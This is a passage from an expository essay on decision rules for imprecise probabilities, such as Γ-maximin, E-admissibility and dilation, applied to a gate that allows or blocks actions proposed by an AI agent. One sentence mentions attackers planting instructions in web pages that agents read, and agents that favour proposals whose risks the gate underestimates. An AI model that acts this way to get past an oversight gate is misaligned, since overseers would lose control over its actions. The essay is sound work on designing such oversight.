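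K must also be closed if the justifying prior is to belong to it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that when the set is convex but not closed, Γ-maximin can fail to identify the actions that maximise expected utility under some distribution in the set, even when mixtures are available. For instance, if p is known only to be strictly above 0.5 and at most 0.75, the greatest lower bound on expected utility is 0.5 for both the coin toss and A, so they tie even though A has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

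These complications mostly disappear when a gate compares one proposed action with a default of fixed utility 0. If the gate allowed the action with probability q, the lowest expected utility would be q times the lowest expected utility of allowing it outright. When the latter is negative, such as the −6.5 for the database change with a harm probability between 0.01 and 0.15, any q above zero is worse than blocking. When it is positive, q = 1 is best. Randomising therefore never helps, and the gate reaches the same verdict as an expected-utility maximiser who holds the most pessimistic prior for that proposal. That prior can differ between proposals, which matters for a gate that judges many of them.

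Hedging becomes relevant when the default is uncertain too. Suppose an agent proposes a security patch that might break a server, while leaving the server unpatched might let an attacker in. Few operators would accept a gate that decides by coin toss whether to allow the patch. But an operator with many similar servers can get much the same hedge by patching half of them, as long as the total loss is the sum of the losses on each server.

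### The axioms behind the rule

So far the credal set has been an input. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in the version of their theorem published in 1989, start instead from a person's preferences and derive both the set and the rule. They consider acts, each of which assigns a lottery with known odds to every state. To mix two acts f and g with weight α is to receive, in each state, what f gives with probability α and what g gives otherwise. An act is constant if it gives the same lottery in every state. The theorem uses six axioms:

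- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- Certainty independence: the person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f with h to the same mixture of g with h, for any constant act h.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, f is at least as good as g.
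- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f.
- Non-degeneracy: the person is not indifferent among all acts.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some non-empty, closed, convex set of distributions, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Adding the sixth axiom makes the set unique too.

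The second axiom is the important departure from expected utility. The standard version, full independence, allows h to be any act, and A and B show why a cautious person might reject it. Under Γ-maximin, the person is indifferent between A and B, which are each worth 0.25. Full independence then requires them to remain indifferent when each option is mixed equally with B, which means indifference between the A–B mixture and B itself. But the mixture is worth 0.5 and B only 0.25, because mixing A with B creates a hedge. A constant act such as C cannot hedge anything, so mixing either A or B equally with C gives 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.325, and the person remains indifferent. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that a person can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary act, and so is less likely to reverse a preference because of it.

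The proof begins with constant acts. For these, certainty independence is the ordinary independence axiom of expected-utility theory, so the usual argument supplies a utility function. Every other act is exactly as good as some constant act and takes that act's utility as its value. Certainty independence implies that doubling an act's utilities doubles its value, and that adding 0.2 to all of them raises its value by 0.2. Uncertainty aversion then makes the value of each act its minimum expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

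A mixture of two acts is worth at least the average of their values. If the acts have equal values, uncertainty aversion implies this directly. If they don't, adding a constant to the lower-valued one makes them equal. Say one act is worth 0.25 and the other 0.45. Raising the first by 0.2 makes both worth 0.45, so an equal mixture is worth at least 0.45. That mixture includes half of the added 0.2, so without it the mixture is worth at least 0.35, the average of the original values.

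A valuation with these properties is concave, like the surface of a dome. At each point of a dome, a plane touches the surface and lies on or above it everywhere else. Here each plane gives the expected utility of acts under one distribution, and these distributions make up the credal set. The value of an act is the height of the lowest plane at that point, which is the act's lowest expected utility. If the person were always indifferent between a mixture and the equally good acts in it, the surface would be flat and a single prior would be enough.

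### What the theorem leaves open

The derived set does not necessarily represent what the person believes or what their evidence supports. As Nehring (2009) explains in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, a representation theorem redescribes behaviour compactly, and the same behaviour can have different causes.

The set may understate the ambiguity. Suppose someone has no evidence about E but is only partly pessimistic, and values each act at 0.75 times its lowest expected utility plus 0.25 times its highest. With p anywhere from 0 to 1, this person values A and B at 0.25, C at 0.4 and the coin toss at 0.5. Γ-maximin with p between 0.25 and 0.75 gives the same values for every act that depends only on E. An observer could not tell from these choices whether the person had moderate evidence and was completely cautious, or had no evidence and was only partly cautious.

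The set may also overstate the ambiguity in a person's beliefs. Suppose someone firmly assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four states, but values every act at the average of its two worst outcomes. These preferences satisfy all the axioms, and the set derived from them contains every distribution that gives no state more than 1/2, even though the person's beliefs are precise.

Nehring addresses this by treating the set of reasonable priors as a separate input and requiring choices to respond to it. Under suitable axioms, the person then takes the minimum over exactly that set. A gate's designer works in the same direction, from evidence to a set to a verdict. But the theorem doesn't justify the step from evidence to a set, and the earlier comparison of credal sets built from the same hundred test runs showed how much depends on that step.

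Weak order is open to doubt as a requirement of rationality, because it requires an agent to compare any two acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mark Kaplan's distinction between being indifferent, which means judging two things equally good, and being undecided. Adding a small bonus to one option makes an indifferent person prefer it, but often leaves an undecided person undecided. Someone with poor evidence about E could reasonably remain unsure whether A plus 0.01 is better than B. Γ-maximin treats A and B as exactly tied, so it ranks A plus 0.01 above B.

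*Objective and Subjective Rationality* keeps both attitudes by defining two relations between acts. Choosing f over g is "objectively rational" if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in a set, and "subjectively rational" if f's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as g's. The first relation leaves many pairs unranked, while the second uses the same priors to rank every pair. Nehring describes an axiom of caution from related work by Gilboa and co-authors that fills the gaps. It favours a constant act over an uncertain one unless the person can establish that the uncertain act is at least as good.

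For a gate with a fixed default, this axiom puts the burden of proof on the action, so the gate blocks it unless it is at least as good as blocking under every distribution in the set. A designer can defend this as a policy without claiming that all rational agents must share it. Nehring calls ambiguity aversion only "semi-rational" and objects to putting all the weight on the worst prior.

### Ellsberg's choices as evidence

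The usual evidence that reasonable people accept uncertainty aversion is Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. As explained earlier, no single prior fits the common preferences for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". These preferences violate full independence. An equal mixture of the bets on red and yellow gives half a chance of winning on "red or yellow", and an equal mixture of the bets on black and yellow gives half a chance on "black or yellow". Full independence would therefore require anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" as well. But the bet on yellow is not a constant act. It hedges the bet on black, because the black and yellow balls always total 60, but it doesn't hedge the bet on red.

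Gilboa and Schmeidler use an example with two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds an unknown mixture of the two colours. People don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single prior can explain this, because it would have to give black and red in the second urn a probability below 1/2 each, and the two must add up to 1. If the credal set contains every possible composition, the lowest probability of winning a bet on either colour in the second urn is 0. But a person who tosses a fair coin to pick the colour wins with probability exactly 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so anyone who can commit to the toss has no reason under Γ-maximin to avoid the second urn.

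In an experiment Yoram Halevy published in 2007, about 80% of subjects were averse to ambiguity. But some studies have found that most people prefer the ambiguous option when they face losses instead of gains, which makes it harder to base a rule about harm on ordinary preferences.

Halevy also tested whether subjects could reduce compound lotteries, which means multiplying known probabilities through a two-stage gamble. About 84% of subjects failed, and 95% of those who failed were ambiguity averse. Of those who succeeded, 96% were indifferent to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, cite this result as a sign that the common choices are mistakes, which some people make because they misapply a sensible habit.

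The habit is the suspicion that whoever offers a bet has an advantage. It serves people well when they buy a used car or bet on a horse, but not in a laboratory where nobody can alter the urn. On this account, a standard game-theoretic model explains the choices without weakening independence or replacing the single prior. It also implies that an investor should worry about an unfamiliar prospect if the seller is better informed, but much less if both sides are equally ignorant.

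Al-Najjar and Weinstein published a later version of the critique as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), which drew several replies. They test rationality by whether people stand by their choices once someone has explained the consequences, and they argue that the consequences over a sequence of decisions are embarrassing. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the test but answers that no basic principle of rationality requires everyone to feel embarrassed. He argues that if a person has thought the consequences through and still holds the preferences, a theorist who objects is only expressing a different taste. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, considers the focus on Ellsberg's examples too narrow, since they are not the best setting for understanding why a reasonable person would be sensitive to ambiguity. Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar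 and Weinstein that the existing models fail to present the choices as rational responses to ambiguity, but he thinks that ambiguity is real and calls for some departure from expected utility.

Halevy's figures weaken the case for Γ-maximin based on people's preferences. If most people who choose cautiously also mishandle known probabilities, their choices are poor evidence of what a careful reasoner would do. Siniscalchi's reply defends people who have reflected on their preferences, but the experiment doesn't show how many subjects would have kept theirs after reflection.

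The explanation from manipulated odds justifies caution better in a gate than in a laboratory subject. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard caution as entirely rational when whoever offers a gamble may know more about the odds or be able to change them. A gate faces such an opponent when an attacker plants instructions in a web page that an AI agent reads, or when the agent itself favours proposals whose risks the gate underestimates. Their argument supports caution in those cases, though they would want the designer to model what the opponent knows and wants, which could give a narrower set of probabilities than one chosen without an opponent in mind. When the uncertainty comes from untested but non-malicious software, nobody is manipulating the odds, so the worst-case rule needs a different justification.

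## Other rules for the same credal set

Two people can agree on a credal set K and on every utility and still choose different actions, because decision theorists have proposed several rules for using the set. All of these rules reduce to expected-utility maximisation when K contains a single distribution. The main rivals of Γ-maximin are:

- Γ-maximax chooses the action with the highest upper expectation, which makes it the optimistic counterpart of Γ-maximin.
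- The Hurwicz mixture scores each action by α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest, and chooses the highest score. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of caution.
- Interval dominance rejects an action if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.
- Maximality rejects an action if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in K.
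- E-admissibility rejects an action unless it maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in K.
- Minimax regret measures how far an action's expected utility falls short of the best available under each distribution, and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. (The regret rule in the previous section compared actions state by state instead.)

### Six bets on one coin

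Troffaes compared most of these rules on a coin whose probability of heads, p, is between 0.28 and 0.7. There are six options.

| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
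| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

The rules select quite different options. Troffaes's comparison covers all the rows below except the Hurwicz mixture and minimax regret.

| Rule | Options selected | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 5 | a score for each option on its own |
| Γ-maximax | 2 | a score for each option on its own |
| Hurwicz mixture, α = 0.5 | 3 | a score for each option on its own |
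| Minimax regret | 5 | a score that depends on the other options |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | the whole menu at once |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | pairs of options |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | pairs of options |

Option 4 is worth at most 2.30, less than the certain 2.35 from option 5, so even interval dominance rejects it. Option 6 survives interval dominance because its range overlaps every other option's. But option 1 is better than option 6 by at least 0.02 at every admissible p, so maximality rejects option 6. Interval dominance does not, because it compares option 6 at its best p with option 1 at its worst.

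Option 5 is maximal, since each rival is worth less than 2.35 somewhere in the range, but it is never the best option. Option 2 is best when p is below 0.4, option 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3. Option 5 is therefore not E-admissible, even though Γ-maximin selects it.

The Hurwicz mixture agrees with Γ-maximin only if α is above 5/6. It selects option 3 for α between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 2 for α below 1/7. Only a very cautious decision maker would give up option 3, which is worth between 2.28 and 2.70, for a certain 2.35.

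Minimax regret gives the same answer as Γ-maximin for the coin but not for the database change. With a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.15, allowing the change can be worse than blocking it by up to 6.5 in expected value, and blocking it can be worse than allowing it by up to 8.9, so minimax regret allows the change. Minimax regret gives a missed benefit the same weight as a loss of the same size, whereas Γ-maximin compares only the worst-case expected value of each action.

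### How the rules are related

Troffaes proves that every Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. A Γ-maximax choice is E-admissible because it is best under the distribution that gives it its highest expected utility. An E-admissible option is maximal because it is best under some distribution, so no other option is better under all of them. Interval dominance eliminates an option when its highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. The other option is then better under every distribution, so the eliminated option is not maximal.

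Γ-maximin choices need not be E-admissible, as option 5 shows, but they are always maximal if K is closed. Suppose Γ-maximin selects a, and some alternative b has a higher expected utility than a under every distribution in K. Because K is closed, it contains a distribution P\* under which b's expected utility is lowest. Then

L(b) = (expected utility of b under P\*) > (expected utility of a under P\*) ≥ L(a).

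So b's lowest expected utility is higher than a's, and Γ-maximin would not have selected a. The argument can fail if K is not closed, as in the previous section's example with an open end.

The Hurwicz mixture also chooses a maximal option, because an option that is better under every distribution has a higher minimum and a higher maximum expected value. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) proves that the minimax-regret choice is maximal too. So every rule here that normally returns one option chooses a maximal one.

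Troffaes points out an advantage of the rules that can return several options: they return fewer as K shrinks, so the number of options reflects how much the evidence has settled. Γ-maximin usually returns one option even under complete ignorance, so an operator who sees only its choice cannot tell whether the evidence was strong.

But a long list may be of little use. Nakharutai and colleagues note that maximality can return every option, and they propose a regret rule that returns at most a preset number of options, k. In their example with five options and three states, maximality keeps four. With k = 1, the regret rule returns the fourth option, which is also the Γ-maximin choice. With k = 2, it returns the first and second options and drops the fourth. Only the second option can beat the first by much, so a list containing both leaves little regret. A reviewer who asks for two options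 instead of one may therefore not see the option that the rule would return alone.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. For n options, interval dominance needs 2n lower or upper expectations, and maximality needs n² − n, one for each ordered pair. With 100 options, interval dominance needs 200 and maximality needs 9,900. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, since it never removes a maximal or E-admissible option. E-admissibility takes one linear programme per option, but each programme has n extra constraints.

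### The case for E-admissibility

E-admissibility and Γ-maximin disagree most clearly in the choice among A, B and C from the previous section. A pays 1 if an event happens, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and C pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. Γ-maximin selects C. E-admissibility allows A and B but excludes C, because at every probability either A or B has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality allows all three.

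Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends E-admissibility by analogy with belief. He argues that we should not choose an option after ruling out every distribution under which it would be best, just as we should not judge a statement true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

Levi's second argument uses two bets on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The first bet wins $55 if the event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. The second does the reverse, and the decision maker may also decline both. At a probability of 0.5 each bet is worth $5, and at any other probability one of them is worth more, so declining is never best. In another version, the prizes are $45 and the losses are $55. Both bets then have negative expected value when the probability is near 0.5, so declining is best there. E-admissibility permits declining in the second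 version but not in the first. Maximality permits all three options in both versions, which Levi takes as evidence that it ignores relevant information about utilities. Γ-maximin selects declining in both versions.

Levi reports that Walley, who defends maximality, replies that the E-admissible and maximal options are the same if the decision maker can also choose any random mixture of the options. In the coin problem, choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected utility of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than option 5's 2.35. Γ-maximin would also select this mixture over option 5. Levi accepts the mathematics but considers menus with all such mixtures the exception.

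When mixtures are unavailable, the argument against C seems weaker to me than Levi's analogy suggests.

A decision maker who knows that C is not the best option still doesn't know which of the others is better, and a wrong guess lowers the expected utility to 0.25. They can reasonably accept a guaranteed 0.4 to avoid that risk.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues add an argument from independence, the axiom that Γ-maximin violates. If neither of two options is E-admissible, no mixture of them is either, because under any distribution a mixture has no higher expected value than the better of the two. Γ-maximin rejects both A and B in favour of C, but accepts a coin toss between A and B as a hedge.

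E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin all avoid sure loss, so this standard test of decision rules doesn't distinguish them. The same paper proves that under all three, no finite combination of bets can lose in every state if the rule strictly favours each bet over not betting. A combination that lost in every state would have a negative expected value under every distribution in K. For any such distribution, at least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value too, and none of the three rules would strictly favour that bet. Seidenfeld's other main objection to Γ-maximin concerns sequences of decisions, which the next section covers.

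### Breaking ties and returning a choice

E-admissibility often leaves several options open. Levi allows the decision maker to choose among them by security, which can mean an option's lowest expected utility. When only A and C are available, both are E-admissible and C has the better security. When B is also available, C is no longer E-admissible, so security is compared only between A and B, which tie. Levi doesn't require choosing by security, and he regards it as expressing a further aim of the decision maker, not a pessimistic view of the probabilities.

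Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, objects to how these choices change with the available options. Under Levi's combined rule, someone who picks A from all three options should switch to C on learning that B is unavailable. Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and asks for steak instead. E-admissibility without the tie-break has a related oddity, since it permits C when the only alternative is A or B, but not when both are available.

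Γ-maximin avoids these reversals because it scores each option independently of the menu. Levi reports that Gärdenfors and Sahlin count this as an advantage of their rule. Nehring disagrees and holds that a choice meant to be robust across distributions may legitimately depend on the menu. On Nehring's view, ambiguity aversion appears only when a theorist insists on consistency between menus.

Supporters of Γ-maximin can also reply that the decision maker eventually has to choose. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016) describes the complete ranking in such models as the one a person expresses "if he has to make a choice". According to *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, the decision maker can convince others that a choice is right if every distribution supports it. A worst-case choice need only meet a weaker standard, which is that others cannot convince the decision maker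 it is wrong.

The need to act is a good reason to want a rule that selects one option rather than a list of permissible ones, but it isn't a reason to choose Γ-maximin in particular. Except when options tie exactly, the Hurwicz mixture, minimax regret, and E-admissibility with a tie-break also select one option.

The dispute between Levi and the supporters of Γ-maximin doesn't affect a gate that compares one proposed action with blocking, because Levi's combined rule and Γ-maximin give the same verdict when there are only two options. If one option fails E-admissibility, the other is better under every distribution and so also has the higher worst-case expected utility. If both are E-admissible, Levi's security tie-break picks the one with the higher worst-case expected utility, as Γ-maximin does. Without the tie-break, E-admissibility permits both allowing and blocking whenever each is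 better under some distribution, so the gate would need a further condition, such as the unanimity requirement described in a later section.

The difference matters in practice when an agent submits several alternatives. Suppose a server has one of two faults, and the agent can apply a repair for the first, a repair for the second, or a workaround that helps a little in either case. With utilities like those of A, B and C, Γ-maximin selects the workaround and Levi's rule selects one of the repairs.

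### Weakly dominated options

One option weakly dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in K and higher under at least one. Γ-maximin can still rank two such options equally. In Bradley's example, a coin has a completely unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. The first bet pays whenever the second does, and much more often for most biases. But both have a lowest expected value of £0, when the coin never lands heads, and a highest of £1, when it always does. Any rule that uses only the lowest and highest expected values, including every Hurwicz mixture, must therefore treat the bets as equal. E-admissibility also permits the ten-toss bet, because it ties for best in both of these cases.

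Removing weakly dominated options before applying Γ-maximin prevents the rule from choosing one. On a finite menu, removing them afterwards, from the options tied for best, gives the same result. This is because an option that weakly dominates a Γ-maximin choice has a lowest expected utility at least as high, so the two are tied.

Troffaes's state-by-state filter from the previous section is enough for Bradley's two bets but not for all cases. If a fourth option, D, pays 0.25 for certain, and A's probability of winning is between 0.25 and 0.75, both have a lowest expected utility of 0.25. The filter keeps both because D pays more than A if A loses. But A has the higher expected utility under every distribution in K except the one that gives it a 0.25 probability of winning, where the two are equal, so comparing expected utilities across K breaks the tie in A's favour.

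If the upper probability of harm from the database change is exactly 1/11, the change and blocking both have a lowest expected utility of 0, so the tie-break applies. The change is better than blocking under any distribution in K that puts the probability of harm below 1/11, so the gate should allow the change if K contains such a distribution.

The tie-break does not help with options that only just escape dominance. Bradley adds a small bonus to the ten-toss bet, paid whatever happens. With a bonus of £0.01, the ten-toss bet has a lowest expected value of £0.01, while the one-toss bet's is still 0, so Γ-maximin strictly prefers the ten-toss bet. Yet the one-toss bet has the higher expected value for any probability of heads between about 0.01 and 0.999. At 0.5, it is worth £0.50 and the ten-toss bet about £0.011. Minimax regret more sensibly selects the one-toss bet, because its expected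 value is at most £0.01 below that of the ten-toss bet, whereas the ten-toss bet can fall short by about £0.69.

This problem seems more serious for Γ-maximin than the exact ties, and it arises because the credal set includes coins that can never land heads. If the probability of heads is instead at least 0.05, the lowest expected value is £0.05 for the one-toss bet and barely more than £0.01 for the ten-toss bet, so Γ-maximin selects the one-toss bet. Non-domination removes only weakly dominated options, and Bradley finds some fault in every rule that is more selective. Bradley concludes that theorists may have to settle for a rule that rejects bad options without endorsing every option that remains.

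### What choices reveal about a credal set

A designer who wants to build a credal set from reviewers' opinions needs a way to elicit those opinions. For a single probability, the usual method is a strictly proper scoring rule, which penalises inaccurate forecasts so that a person minimises their expected penalty only by reporting their actual probability. One example is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast of q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't.

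*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) works out which forecasts are acceptable to someone who has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. This depends on the person's decision rule. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in the set. Under maximality, they also include every value between those probabilities, as well as the end points of the range.

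Γ-maximin produces a single forecast. With the Brier score, a forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If the person's range includes 0.5, any other forecast has a higher expected penalty under some probability in the range, so 0.5 is the Γ-maximin forecast. If the range doesn't include 0.5, the forecast is the end of the range nearest 0.5. The paper gives another strictly proper score for which about 0.577 takes the place of 0.5.

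| Forecaster's set | Acceptable under E-admissibility | Acceptable under maximality | Γ-maximin, Brier score | Γ-maximin, other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| exactly 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first row matters when the set contains the opinions of two experts who share a judgement, such as independence, that a mixture of their opinions may not preserve. E-admissibility recovers the two original opinions, whereas maximality adds their mixtures. Adding up scores for many events extends the method from one event to whole distributions, with corresponding results for each rule.

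E-admissibility can distinguish between credal sets even more finely. In the earlier paper on pairwise comparisons, Schervish and colleagues describe two sets over three states that differ in whether they include one boundary distribution, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and an option that ties for best only under that distribution. E-admissibility permits the option only for the set that includes the distribution, while maximality permits it for both.

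These results favour E-admissibility as a way to measure opinions, but they don't show that it leads to better actions. A designer could ask reviewers for every forecast they find acceptable, build the credal set from the answers, and then apply Γ-maximin to the proposed action. Asking each reviewer for one scored forecast would be riskier. A reviewer who follows Γ-maximin and thinks the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.15 will report 0.15 under the Brier score. If the designer treats that as a best estimate and adds a safety margin, the designer will allow for the same uncertainty twice.

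## New evidence: dilation, the value of information and plans that come apart

The comparisons so far kept the credal set fixed, but a gate may evaluate a proposal, run a scan and evaluate the proposal again with the new evidence. A decision maker with one prior updates it by Bayes' rule, which replaces the probability of X with its probability given the new evidence E, P(X and E)/P(E). The standard method for a credal set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and drops any member that assigned E a probability of zero.

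Often this does what one would hope. Take the database change, with utility +10 if harmless, −100 if harmful and a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.15. Now add a scan that flags 90% of harmful changes and 5% of harmless ones. A clean scan lowers the top of the range to

0.15 × 0.1 / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.95) ≈ 0.018.

The lowest expected utility rises from −6.5 to about 8.0, and the gate allows the change. A flag moves the range to 0.15–0.76, which is wider than before but lies entirely above the threshold of 1/11, so blocking has the higher expected utility under every member of the set.

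### Dilation

Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities, no matter what the evidence turns out to be. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and F is an unrelated event, such as an untested server running out of memory tonight. The probability of F, written f, could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A colleague who has seen both results reveals only whether "heads if and only if F" is true, which it is if the coin lands heads and F happens, or if the coin lands tails and F doesn't happen.

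1. Heads with F has probability f/2, and tails without F has probability (1 − f)/2. The statement therefore holds with probability 1/2, whatever f is.
2. If it holds, the probability of heads becomes (f/2)/(1/2) = f.
3. If it fails, heads can only have come without F, so the probability of heads becomes 1 − f.

Before the answer, every member of the credal set gave heads a probability of 0.5. After either answer, the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. This is dilation, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* as a uniform loss of precision.

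Once the colleague has confirmed the statement, heads and F are either both true or both false, so it is reasonable for heads to take on F's uncertainty. It is still odd that the person knows today that either answer will leave them with the wide range, yet cannot adopt that range now because the coin is fair.

A single prior never behaves like this, because today's probability is always the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. The same is true of each member of the credal set. With f = 0.1, the probability of heads goes to 0.1 after one answer and to 0.9 after the other, which averages to 0.5. The low end of the range comes from f = 0.1 after one answer and from f = 0.9 after the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the range of probabilities for an event leaves out part of the belief state. Here, the range leaves out the fact that no single f makes heads unlikely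 after both answers.

### A gate with one more alarm

Dilation can make a gate block an action that it would otherwise allow. Suppose engineers know from a long record that a database change has a probability of harm of exactly 0.08, so allowing it has an expected utility of 1.2. They then install a crude alarm that goes off for half of all harmless changes. The rate at which it goes off for harmful changes, r, is not yet known and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

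If the alarm sounds, the probability of harm is 0.08r/(0.08r + 0.46), which ranges from 0.017 to 0.135. If it stays silent, 1 − r replaces r in the formula, and the range is the same. At 0.135, the expected utility of the change is −4.9. The gate therefore blocks the change whether or not the alarm sounds, although it would allow the change if there were no alarm.

| What engineers know about r | Harm if the alarm sounds | Harm if it stays silent |
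|---|---|---|
| between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.017 to 0.135: block | 0.017 to 0.135: block |
| between 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.08 to 0.135: block | 0.017 to 0.08: allow |

The second row assumes only that the alarm is at least as likely to sound for a harmful change as for a harmless one. Knowing the signal's direction is enough to stop the dilation, even though the signal's strength is still unclear. This is a reason to test a new monitor on known cases before feeding its readings to the gate.

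The ε-contamination sets described earlier, which give weight ε to an arbitrary distribution, run into the same trouble through mere detail. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, use a formula for the lower expectation after an observation. It amounts to raising the weight on the worst outcome from ε to

ε / ((1 − ε)p(O) + ε),

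where p(O) is the observation's probability under the estimate. With ε = 0.05 and an estimated harm probability of 0.02, the gate allowed the database change at a lower expected utility of 2.4. Now let it also read a log entry that takes one of five equally likely values, all unrelated to harm under the estimate. The weight on the worst outcome rises to 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21, and the lower expected utility falls to −14.7. It does so for every one of the five values.

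This happens because the arbitrary part of the mixture may put all its probability on a harmful change that produces exactly the log entry that appeared. The rarer the entry, the more probable that change can become after updating. A gate that conditions on a full log, in which every detailed record is rare, would come close to maximin over outcomes and block nearly everything. The designer can avoid this by summarising the log into a few relevant categories before updating.

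### Two choices in a row

Seidenfeld's objection about sequences turns this widening into a loss. It uses the bets A and B from before: A pays 1 if an event E happens, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and the probability of E is between 0.25 and 0.75. A fair coin selects A if it lands heads and B if it lands tails. In a version with prices, the decision maker has two choices at the start:

- Buy now: pay 0.4 for whichever bet the coin will select.
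- Wait: watch the coin land, at no charge, then either buy the selected bet for 0.35 or decline and receive 0.05.

A person who follows Γ-maximin and looks ahead reasons as follows.

1. Buying now gives a known half chance of winning 1, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.
2. If they wait and see heads, A's lowest expected utility after the price is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.1. Declining gives 0.05, so they will decline.
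3. If they see tails, the same calculation for B makes them decline again.
4. Waiting therefore leads to 0.05, and they buy now.

But the person would do better to wait and then buy the selected bet however the coin lands. This plan is worth 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. It delivers the same bet as buying now for 0.05 less, so its payoff is higher in every state of the world. The person pays the extra 0.05 only because they expect not to follow this plan once they have seen the coin.

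The bet that the coin selects wins exactly when the coin lands heads and E is true, or lands tails and E is false. Its probability of winning is 0.5 before the toss and anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 after it, so the loss comes from this widening, which is called dilation.

### The negative value of free information

We can isolate the value of the information by offering the person a choice between buying at 0.35 and taking 0.05, once with the coin hidden and once with it in view. They buy when the coin is hidden, which secures 0.15, but decline when it is in view and get 0.05. Seeing the coin is therefore worth −0.1 to them, and they would pay up to 0.1 to keep it covered.

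Free information cannot lower an expected-utility maximiser's expected utility, because they can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Wasserman and Seidenfeld trace this result to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, and point out that dilation conflicts with it.

The conflict is sharper than a disagreement between two kinds of people, because Ramsey and Good's result holds under every probability in the credal set, so seeing the coin never has a negative value. If the probability of E is 0.25, the best response is to decline after heads, which yields 0.05, and to buy after tails, which yields 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4. The average is 0.225, so seeing the coin is worth 0.075. If the probability is 0.5, seeing the coin is worth nothing.

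The value is negative because the worst distribution changes with the coin. After heads, the person evaluates A as if E had probability 0.25, and after tails, B as if E had probability 0.75. These probabilities cannot both be right, and the coin has no effect on E. Choosing step by step amounts to assuming the opponent described earlier, who sees the coin before setting the probability of E. That caution is appropriate if a real adversary can react to the coin, but otherwise it guards against something that cannot happen.

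Full independence also fails here, as it did for A and B without prices. The person prefers the sure 0.05 to either bet at its price, but values an even mixture of the two purchases at 0.15, because each hedges the other. This hedging makes the rule attractive in a single choice, but the person loses the hedge as soon as they learn which of the two bets they hold.

Γ-maximin can assign a positive value to new evidence. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, a walker decides whether to carry a waterproof and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. With precise probabilities, the forecast is worth 1.2 units of utility. With 10% contamination, it is worth 0.58 under Γ-maximin, and the walker's choices after reading it match the plan made beforehand. The forecast helps because the estimated probability of rain is clearly higher after one prediction than after the other, and the contamination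 is too small to reverse either choice.

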